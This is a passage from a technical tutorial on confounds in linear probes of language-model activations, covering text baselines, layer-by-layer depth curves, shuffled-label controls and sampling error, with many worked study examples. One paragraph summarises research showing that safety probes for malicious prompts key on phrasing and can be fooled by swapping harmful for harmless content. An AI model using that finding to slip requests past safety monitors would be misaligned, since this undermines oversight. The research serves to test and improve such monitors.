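floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The numerator is the average variance of T that remains once O is known. The ceiling uses the same formula, with the full input in place of O. Headroom can vanish because the simple inputs already determine the target, which raises the floor, or because even the full input gives little information about the target, which lowers the ceiling.

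Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer from the input how much their true effects vary. When the data became noisier, the models still extracted about the same share of the available information. The R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest that the representation had deteriorated, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82.

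Probes with very different raw scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. Probes on scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, had R² values of 0.81 and 0.57 on two datasets of this kind. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the probes recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

### Four published studies re-examined

Garg then computed floors for four influential studies from 2022 to 2024. These studies had used probes to argue that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth, and the characteristics of their users. The table gives R² for geography and accuracy for everything else.

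| Target | Floor | Published or repeated probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17–0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
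| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Unstable |

The baselines for place names use only short character sequences from each name. Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about location, but the probes on Llama-2 do much better at world and national scale. Within New York City they do little or no better than the baselines, so we can't tell from their scores whether they are picking up a map of the city or just borough names and numbers in the text.

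In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores all flips. A linear probe for black and white falls below this floor, so disc placement is enough to account for its accuracy. When each disc is instead labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the linear probe recovers most of the headroom. This is good evidence that the model tracks the flips, but finding it depended on choosing the right labels.

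The results on truth are the most relevant to the arithmetic example. A text classifier using only the wording scored close to chance on most of the datasets of true and false statements, but it scored 0.99 and 0.97 on the two that compare the sizes of numbers. Success within those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model represents truth. Testing on a different kind of statement is more informative. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish-English translations, a text classifier scored 0.49 and probes scored 0.97.

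The floor can also fall far below chance when a classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because a large first number indicates a true statement in the first dataset and a false one in the second. The published probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on this test. In such cases, Garg compares raw scores instead of normalised ones.

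For user attributes, text classifiers did almost as well as the probes. The conversations came from language models playing users with particular characteristics, so the wording was meant to reveal the label. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of the signal was the style of the model that wrote the text. Because the text alone predicts the labels so well, high probe accuracy on this dataset can't establish that a model represents its user. The text classifiers' high scores don't rule out such a representation either.

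The normalised scores for published language-model probes are approximate. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for places, truth or user attributes, because predicting them requires knowledge that the probe's training data doesn't contain, so Garg set it to 1. This can only lower a positive normalised score. The estimated floors may make the scores too high, since a stronger text classifier might raise those floors. When the headroom is tiny, as with user attributes, a difference of one or two points between probe and floor changes the normalised score a lot, so comparing the raw accuracies is safer. The result also depends on which simple inputs the researcher allows, so Garg recommends choosing them before seeing the probe scores, or reporting results for several increasingly rich sets.

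### How often text classifiers match probes

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in safety research that closely parallels the user-attribute result. Probes that separate malicious from benign prompts were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based here on word counts and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

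Two classifiers can reach similar accuracy using different cues, so Wang and colleagues edited the text. They replaced harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still labelled most of these prompts malicious, and their accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, because the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious requests.

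For some other targets, probes beat text-only classifiers by more. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scores each probe by its margin over the best of four classifiers that use only features of the question. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the model would answer correctly gained 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between folds. A probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer gained 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Kazei points out that a probe can win by a small margin even without a real signal, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

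The margin can also vary within a single study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the type of each step in a model's reasoning. Probes beat text classifiers overall in all three models. But the text classifier was slightly ahead on steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce these steps with stock phrases.

Two further studies found that probes clearly outperformed text features. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on separate evaluation datasets. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested Wang and colleagues' criticism on a different target, namely whether a safety classifier's decision agrees with its operator's policy. Probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed,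 depending on the classifier and the dataset. Text features caught between 7% and 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every comparison. Taken together, these results don't support a general verdict on probes, so a researcher has to measure the text-only baseline for each dataset and target.

### Deliberately misleading queries

If a nuisance variable and the target normally match, test prompts in which they differ can show which one a classifier relies on. Choo, Song and colleagues' *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran such a test on queries to AI assistants. They labelled each query by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. These three yes-or-no properties define eight classes.

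Choo and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using activations at the last prompt token. They also trained three kinds of text classifier on the same 1,600 queries. The first used words and word pairs, the second added character sequences, and the third used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate language model that summarise a sentence.

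They then tested each method on 920 ordinary queries and 220 misleading ones. In one misleading query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The answer is in the query, but the title suggests that the assistant has to look up live inventory data. The table shows how often each method got all three properties right, which random guessing would do 12.5% of the time.

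| Method | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes beat the best text classifier by 7 to 9 percentage points on ordinary queries and by 20 to 24 on misleading ones. Ordinary queries had understated the difference because surface cues were usually enough to classify them. The misleading wording also strongly affected the probes, whose accuracy fell by at least 30 points. Language models wrote and screened the misleading queries, and Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test.

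A similar test for the confounded arithmetic dataset would add true statements with odd answers, such as "37 + 48 = 85", and false ones with even answers. A classifier that had learned parity would get all of them wrong.

### What a text baseline misses

Simple text classifiers capture little of a text's meaning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a TF-IDF sentiment classifier and 0.97 for a method based on activations, and attributes the gap to negation and sarcasm. For example, "not bad" is praise, although both words usually indicate negative sentiment.

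The gap between n-gram classifiers and language models in detecting sentiment is welcome when sentiment is the target, because it leaves room to improve on the classifier, but it is a problem when sentiment is a nuisance variable. If the clean prompts in a dataset tend to express approval in varied and indirect ways, an n-gram classifier might score close to chance while the language model detects the difference easily.

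Plausibility can be a similar confound in studies of truth. False statements about the world are often unlikely, and a model can respond to how unexpected a statement is without representing whether it is true. An n-gram classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no knowledge of the world, so it will usually miss a difference in plausibility between the classes. One possible check is to compare the probabilities that a separate language model assigns to the statements in each class.

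Sentence embeddings capture some of what word counts miss, but they don't always give a higher baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty, so chance accuracy was 16.7%. A classifier using weighted word counts (TF-IDF) reached 73% accuracy, while one using sentence embeddings reached 62%.

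A text classifier's score also depends on how much training data it has. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a TF-IDF classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Patching datasets often have only a few hundred pairs, so a low floor may mean that the classifier had too few examples to learn a cue that the language model had already learned in training.

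## How to probe a paired dataset layer by layer

A linear probe trained to tell clean activations from corrupted ones can use any linearly readable difference between them, including differences in plausibility or tone that word counts miss, while a text classifier can use only the features a researcher gives it. The target variable is one of those differences, so we should expect high accuracy somewhere in the model even without a confound. The layers and positions at which the probe succeeds are therefore more informative than its best score.

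### The procedure

1. Label every prompt clean or corrupted, and divide the pairs into balanced folds, keeping both members of a pair together.
2. Choose the positions to read. These should include the final token, each position where the prompts differ, and the average over all positions.
3. Run the model on every prompt without patching, and store the residual stream at layer 0 and after every block. A model with 32 blocks gives 33 vectors per prompt for each choice of position.
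4. For each layer, rescale the entries of the vectors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, using the training prompts only, and fit a regularised logistic regression.
5. Score the regression on the held-out pairs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the controls described below, and compute the text baseline on the same folds.
7. Plot held-out accuracy against layer to get the depth curve. Draw one curve for each choice of position, with the text baseline as a horizontal line.

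*Spontaneous Context Restoration* trained a probe of almost exactly this kind on the final token, at every fifth layer and at the last layer. Skipping layers saves computation, but a check for confounds needs both layer 0 and layer 1, because the first attention block greatly changes what information a position can contain.

The regression needs regularisation because activation vectors are so long. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts without error. With a few hundred pairs, it would reach 100% on its own training prompts even if the labels were random. A regularised regression minimises

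average logistic loss + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ determines how much large weights count against the fit. This discourages the probe from relying on quirks of individual prompts. The researcher should choose λ using the training folds alone, since choosing it by test accuracy would inflate the score.

### What each position can contain

At layer 0, the vector at position i is the token's embedding E(xᵢ). Models with learned absolute position embeddings, such as GPT-2, add a second vector P(i) for the position. Llama and many other recent models encode position during attention instead, so two prompts that end in the same token have identical layer 0 vectors at the final position. A probe has to give both the same label, so it gets exactly one prompt in each pair right and scores 50%. This would be true even if every clean prompt were in English and every corrupted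 one in French, as long as they all ended in the same token. In GPT-2, the vector at the final position also depends on the prompt's length, so the probe could do better than 50% if the clean prompts were longer.

Prompts often share an ending. Every prompt in the arithmetic dataset ends with "True or false?", and chat software typically adds the same tokens to the end of every message. In these cases, a probe on only the final token would have chance accuracy at layer 0, however badly confounded the prompts were.

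Averaging the layer 0 embeddings over a prompt's T positions gives

(1/T) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) = Σᵥ f(v) E(v)

where f(v) is the share of the prompt's tokens that are token v. The average therefore contains token frequencies but not word order. It can also reveal length, because a token that occurs exactly once in every prompt has a frequency of 1/T.

A linear probe on this average is a bag-of-words classifier in which token v has the weight w·E(v). Tokens with similar embeddings get similar weights, so the probe can classify words that were not in its training data. The blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 1B. The prompts placed positive or negative adjectives in fixed templates, and the 48 held-out prompts used adjectives that were absent from the training prompts. The probe still classified all 48 correctly at layer 0, because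 adjectives such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. A classifier based on word counts would have had no weights for the new adjectives, so a low text baseline does not guarantee a low score at layer 0.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared probing the final token with probing the average across tokens. They used a language model to write pairs of short texts with the same structure, one expressing ambition and one not, and then probed Llama-3-8B. At layer 0, accuracy was close to 50% for the final token and 87% for the average. After one transformer block, accuracy for the final token rose to 81%.

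Such a jump is possible because an attention head in the first block that puts most of its attention on one word can copy information about that word to the end of the prompt, however far back the word is. The MLP can then start to combine the information the heads have copied. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, one head attending to the printed answer could bring its parity to the final position at layer 1. A final-token curve that starts at 50% and then rises is therefore compatible with a confound in a single word.

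A probe trained on the average over positions can also miss a confound. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, true statements contain zero or two odd numbers and false ones contain one or three, so no single cut-off on this count separates the classes. A probe at the position of the printed answer can separate them perfectly by parity if the embeddings encode parity in a linearly readable way. If the prompts differ at several positions, a researcher can train a separate probe at each.

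| Position | At layer 0 | From layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Its own token | Can include any earlier token |
| Differing position | The token that differs | Can include any earlier token as well |
| Average over positions | The frequency of each token | A mixture from the whole prompt |

Deeper layers still carry information about the token at each position. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from the activation at its position. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the models, and partly recovered afterwards. A probe at a position where the paired prompts differ may therefore still be detecting the word itself many layers into the model.

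### When the two classes have the same mean

Balancing a dataset can force a logistic probe to 50% even though the vectors contain information about the label. Suppose half of n prompts are clean (y = 1) and half are corrupted (y = 0), and let pᵢ be the probability of "clean" that the probe assigns to prompt i, whose vector is hᵢ:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

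The gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, is

for w: (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ

for b: (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

If w and b are both zero, every pᵢ is ½, so pᵢ − yᵢ is −½ for clean prompts and +½ for corrupted ones. These values cancel in the gradient for b because the classes are the same size. The gradient for w becomes

¼ × (mean of the corrupted vectors − mean of the clean vectors)

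which is zero if the means are equal. The logistic loss is convex, so any point with a zero gradient is a global minimum. The penalty λ‖w‖² is also smallest at zero weights, so it does not move the minimum. The best probe on these data therefore gives every prompt a probability of ½, and its accuracy is 50%.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for removing concepts from activations, proves that if the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss. This is because replacing every vector with its class mean can't raise a linear predictor's loss, and if the means are equal, the replacement makes the classes indistinguishable. The paper also proves that if the means differ, some linear probe has a lower logistic loss than a constant.

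In the balanced arithmetic dataset, both classes contain the same printed answers equally often, so at the answer position they have exactly the same vectors at layer 0, and no classifier can tell them apart. Averaging each prompt's vectors over positions also gives equal class means, because the two prompts in a pair share their operands and the answers balance out. But the individual averaged vectors differ between the classes.

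A linear threshold can use that difference. For example, a rule that labels a statement true only if it contains no odd numbers gets six of the eight balanced statements right and fails only on "37 + 48 = 85" and "43 + 48 = 91". This rule is linear on the averaged embeddings if they encode parity linearly. The label is an exclusive or (XOR) of two parities, because a statement is false when the printed answer and the correct sum differ in parity. A straight line can put three of the four XOR cells on the correct side. Logistic regression minimises the loss rather than the number of errors. It does not learn this rule, because any weights that favour the rule add at least as much loss on the fourth cell as they remove from the other three.

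A logistic probe's 50% accuracy does not rule out a better linear threshold. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can also be informative by AUROC when the means are equal, and that equal means in the data used for fitting guarantee nothing about new data. Unbalanced folds make the means in the training data unequal, so a probe can score below chance even when the full dataset is balanced.

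Leung used an XOR label for a second experiment on sentiment. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. The probe on the averaged embeddings scored 0.500 at layer 0 on 64 held-out prompts. If "not" makes a prompt one token longer in a design like this, each of its tokens has slightly less weight in the average, and the class means no longer match exactly. Adding a word such as "very" to the prompts without "not" would fix this.

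### Shuffled labels and selectivity

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it scores when there is nothing to learn. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permutes the training labels, leaves the activations and test labels unchanged, and retrains the probe. With paired prompts, a researcher could instead flip a coin for each training pair and swap its two labels on heads, so every pair still has one clean and one corrupted member. Over many repetitions, the average accuracy on a balanced test set should be about 50%.

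A single shuffle can be misleading. Leung reports that the real probe for plain sentiment beat the shuffled one by as much as 0.73. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled probe must have scored 0.27 or less, far below chance. Perhaps the shuffled labels happened to disagree with the real ones more often than they agreed, and the classes were so easy to separate that the probe got most held-out prompts wrong. Repeating the shuffle shows how widely such scores vary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 200 shuffles, and from layer 16 onwards the real probe beat all of them, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005.

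Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing how the model represents it. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, in both the training and test data. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

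| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

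*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

Other work applies the term "selectivity" to plain random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it this way, and Leung uses it for the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on shuffled ones. With held-out prompts and a balanced test set, the shuffled accuracy is 50% on average, so this version adds little information beyond the real-label accuracy.

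Neither control detects a confound, because a confound is a real relation between the activations and the labels. In the confounded arithmetic dataset, a probe that reads parity can score 100% with the real labels and about 50% with shuffled ones, just as a probe that reads truth would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property, but here it would show only that the representation encodes something that varies with the label. When Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised either the training labels or the input tokens, their probes' accuracy fell to around 50%. This check can't rule out confounds either, because probes on a confounded dataset would do the same.

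### Controls for a particular nuisance variable

A shuffle can test for a confound if it preserves the relation between the nuisance variable and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer. Earlier states led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the chain alone.

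The study used two controls for position. The first gave all states at the same position one random label, so a probe could solve the task only by recovering position. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Early states still had more successes than late ones, so a probe that read only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The actual probes did better on the real labels in all 50 cases at the layers of main interest, so position alone does not explain their performance. The average gain in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

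For arithmetic, we would shuffle the labels separately among statements with even answers and those with odd answers. Suppose 80% of the even statements are true and 80% of the odd ones are false. A probe that uses only parity scores 80% before and after the shuffle, while a probe that uses truth is more accurate before the shuffle than after. In the fully confounded dataset, parity determines the label, so the shuffle changes no labels and the probe's accuracy stays the same whatever the model represents. This control also works only for nuisance variables that the researcher has identified.

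### Untrained and smaller models

An untrained control repeats the analysis on a model with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied a sentiment probe to a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and the probe's held-out accuracy was above chance. This is possible because even random embeddings give each token its own vector, so their average still carries information about token frequencies. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomised copies as well as with chance. For probing, this comparison removed some apparent findings and greatly reduced the size of others.

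A dataset can be confounded even if a probe on an untrained model scores low. Random embeddings give 84 and 86 unrelated vectors, so a probe can't apply what it has learned about parity to numbers that were not in its training data. Trained embeddings might let it do so. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later blocks would be a better test for this kind of confound.

A smaller trained model can serve as a richer text baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained a probe to predict which prompts would derail a 70-billion-parameter model's responses. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.866. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which never gave derailed responses, reached 0.72. The paper attributes this to the prompts themselves, because the ones that derailed the larger model were more ambiguous. The smaller model's score accounts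 for 22 of the roughly 37 percentage points by which the larger model's probe beat chance. Part of the remaining gap may come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

For a patching dataset, a suitable smaller model would be unable to do the task under study. If a probe separates true sums from false ones just as well on that model's activations as on those of a model that can add, the probe's success is not evidence of addition.

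### Sampling error

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a probe's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 100 held-out prompts is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so results between about 40% and 60% are unsurprising. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points.

Prompts in the same pair are not independent. For m pairs in which both members have the same probability p of a correct prediction, the standard error becomes

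√(p(1 − p)(1 + ρ)/(2m))

where ρ is the correlation between getting one member right and getting the other right. For 100 pairs at 50%, it is 3.5 points if ρ is 0 and 5 points if ρ is 1, in which case the second member adds no information. If both members have identical vectors, as at a shared final token at layer 0, exactly one prediction in each pair is right. Then ρ is −1 and the standard error is zero.

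The bootstrap avoids the need to estimate ρ. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied it to 2,474 test prompts held out from training. The study drew 1,000 samples of the same size with replacement, recomputed the score on each, and reported the range of the middle 950 scores. With paired prompts, the researcher should draw whole pairs. The spread of scores across cross-validation folds is a less reliable guide to the score's uncertainty, because the folds share most of their training data.

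Choosing the best layer adds the bias that Kazei pointed out. If 33 layers had independent scores, each with a true accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 60% on average. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the actual bias is smaller but hard to calculate. A researcher who wants to report the best layer can also take the highest score from each shuffled run and compare the real maximum with those scores.

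## What high accuracy in the early layers implies

If a probe scores close to 100% at layer 0, the token embeddings alone separate the clean prompts from the corrupted ones, before the model has processed them. Whether this undermines a patching study depends on what the researcher wants the label to measure. Accuracy of 50% at layer 0 doesn't guarantee a sound dataset either, because probes can detect some confounds only in deeper layers.

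### Two curves for sentiment

Leung's two sentiment probes on Gemma 3 1B both reached an accuracy of 1.000, but at different depths. The probe for plain sentiment scored 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there through almost all of the model's 26 blocks, dipping to about 0.96–0.98 in the deepest ones. When the label also depended on negation, accuracy started at chance, took eight blocks to reach 1.000, and remained there.

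| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with negation | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

The flat curve doesn't show where Gemma computes sentiment. The model might well refine its representation in the fifth block, but the curve would look the same because the probe's accuracy is already perfect.

The rising curve is more informative because the probe can succeed only once the model has combined the adjective and the negation in a form a linear classifier can use. With 64 held-out prompts, the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 6 percentage points, so the scores at layers 1 and 3 are compatible with guessing. The improvement is clear only from layer 4, though it may begin earlier.

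This makes fixed thresholds risky. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of how models acquire concepts during training, defines a concept's onset as the first layer where accuracy is at least 0.6. On Leung's curve, that rule would put the onset at layer 2, even though accuracy fell to 0.56 at layer 3.

Leung also warns against reading too much into the "best" layer. The curve shows at which layer the combined sentiment becomes readable to this probe, but not which attention heads or MLPs combine it. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked how well seven concepts separate at each layer of 35 models and found that separation often peaks at several layers. A study that reports only the highest peak would miss the others.

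### Three explanations of a high early score

High accuracy in the first few layers can mean that the dataset has a confound, that the target is a property of the wording, or that the model computes the target within its first blocks.

In the confounded arithmetic dataset, a probe at the printed answer can score 100% at layer 0 from parity alone. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes what seems to be a less obvious confound. The paper breaks a model's activations down into features that each respond to a particular pattern in the text, and traces which features contribute to a probe's output. One early feature was consistently present for reasoning prompts and absent for memorisation prompts. It responded to phrases that offer two options, such as "formal or casual", so it reflected the format of multiple-choice questions, not reasoning. A probe could separate the two kinds of prompt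 by this format.

Other labels describe the words themselves, such as whether a text is formal or in French, so high accuracy at layer 0 is expected. It is harder to say whether toxicity is this kind of label. In the same paper, toxicity was highly predictable at every layer, largely from a small set of early features that respond to vocabulary. That is no problem for a study of abusive language, but in a study of harmful intent, vocabulary is a nuisance variable, because a threat can be polite and a complaint about abuse may quote an insult.

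The study of ambition by Abdelwahab and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Its probe on averaged layer 0 embeddings reached 87% accuracy, only about five percentage points below the 92% for a final-token probe at the last layer. In one of the pairs, the ambitious text begins "I aim to reach a million followers" and the other begins "I need the followers to see this". The layer 0 score can't show whether the word "aim" is an accidental clue or part of what it means to express ambition.

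Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model does more than count words, based on a test with 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences express ambition. At layer 13, a probe on the current word's activation responded to those two sentences and then returned to a low score, while a probe on the running average of all activations so far did not follow the changes. This test is not decisive, because a running average over a whole story dilutes any two sentences, whatever the activations encode, and a probe on the current word could just be responding to words such as "aim". Averaging the layer 0 embeddings over each sentence separately would be a fairer comparison.

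Finally, the model may compute the target early. The first block can already combine "not" with a nearby adjective, so a property that depends on two words could be readable at layer 1.

Two measurements help to tell these explanations apart: accuracy at layer 0, and accuracy on prompts where the suspected cue and the target disagree.

- With a confound in the tokens, accuracy is high at layer 0, but the probe mislabels the prompts where cue and target disagree. A probe that has learned parity will call "37 + 48 = 85" false.
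- With a target that consists of wording, accuracy is also high at layer 0, but nobody can write the disagreeing prompts. Removing the hedges from a request makes it a request without hedges, so the correct label changes too.
- With early computation of the target, accuracy is near chance at layer 0, both at each differing position and for the average. It rises within a few blocks and stays high on the disagreeing prompts.

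Layer 0 is also a demanding baseline for the later layers. For moral contrasts that depend on how words combine, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires probes to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points. This rules out explanations based on word counts, but embeddings also let a probe generalise to words it was not trained on, so a researcher should also check how much the later layers improve on layer 0.

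### Why a low start does not clear a dataset

A probe can detect a confound at layer 0 only if single tokens, or their frequencies, predict it. Many nuisance variables depend on how tokens relate to each other, and a probe can't detect these until the model has combined information from the tokens.

Parity is a confound in the balanced arithmetic dataset, because every false answer has the wrong parity for its operands. A logistic probe scores 50% at layer 0, but its accuracy will rise if the model checks parity in its first few blocks, just as it would if the model had added the numbers.

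Word order causes similar problems. Suppose the true statements have the form "Paris is the capital of France" and the false ones swap the names, as in "France is the capital of Paris". The two sentences contain the same words, so a probe on their averaged embeddings scores 50%. But the false sentences are also bizarre, and the model may respond to this without representing whether an ordinary claim such as "Lyon is the capital of France" is true. A probe on the first name would expose the problem at layer 0, because cities and countries have different embeddings.

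Differences in plausibility are often harder to detect, because how unexpected a word is depends on the words before it, and its embedding at layer 0 contains no information about them. If false statements are less plausible than true ones, at least part of that difference should become decodable only after some processing, when a researcher might mistake it for a representation of truth.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* appears to include a real example of a nuisance variable that emerges late. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that mildly conflicted with values developers commonly train into models, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification in 42 cases and responded in some other way, usually by complying, in the other 58. A probe on the last prompt token predicted whether it would ask for clarification.

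The probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at what the paper calls layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The layer 0 score probably comes from the output of the first block, because the prompts should all end in the same chat token, and a probe on the embeddings would then score exactly 0.5. The score may not reflect a real signal, since the paper claims a better result than shuffled labels only from layer 4 onwards.

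The score of 0.72 on the 1-billion-parameter model suggests that much of what the probe detected was a property of the requests, perhaps their ambiguity, which the paper did not measure separately. A researcher who looked only at the weak early score would have missed this, because the curve on its own looks like that of something the model computes.

A signal in the middle layers can also reflect wording rather than meaning. Rizwan and colleagues compared each text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. At every depth, the models placed some texts closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase, although these errors became less common in the later layers.

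These errors were most frequent around the middle of the models, where token identity is hardest to recover. Wording can therefore affect how a model arranges its activations even where a linear probe cannot easily identify the words. Rizwan and colleagues also cite earlier work that associates middle layers with syntax, so a difference in sentence structure between clean and corrupted prompts might be easiest to detect in the layers that researchers tend to associate with abstract concepts.

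### Gender-associated phrasing

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied how language models respond to phrasing that linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, producing a women-associated and a men-associated version of each. For emails and job applications, the women-associated versions tended to produce plainer responses.

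Probes trained to tell the two versions apart in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an accuracy of about 0.50 at layer 0 and 0.962 at layer 1. Accuracy peaked at 0.988 at layer 5 and stayed above 0.960 through the last layer.

They then copied activations from the men-associated version into a run on the women-associated one. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched next-token distributions, which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and grows as the distributions move apart. The divergence averaged between 6.4 and 6.6 in the first eight layers, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. Van Koevering and Field argue that the two results converge and that the representations found by the probes are therefore functionally meaningful.

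The probe result supports the modest claim that the model's early layers distinguish the two versions, which is unsurprising because the label depends on wording. The chance score at layer 0 is harder to explain because Van Koevering and Field report averaging activations over positions, and averaged embeddings contain word frequencies. These differed considerably. The women-associated email prompts averaged 9.0 hedges, and the others averaged 3.3. A probe on a final token shared by all the prompts would produce the reported pattern, but it is only a guess that they used one.

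The patching result adds less support than it seems to. If the patches covered every position, as the description suggests, patching an early layer comes close to replacing one request with the other, which has a large effect whenever the two requests lead to different outputs. The difference between the texts could explain both the early probe accuracy and the early patching effect, so the agreement between these two results is not independent evidence for a particular representation.

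KL divergence has two further weaknesses. It can't distinguish a patch that moves the output towards the response to the other version from one that merely disrupts the model. It also covers only the next token. In an example from the paper, one response begins with the subject line of the requested email and the other with "I'd be happy to help". A patch could change which opening the model produces without affecting how readable or formal the rest is.

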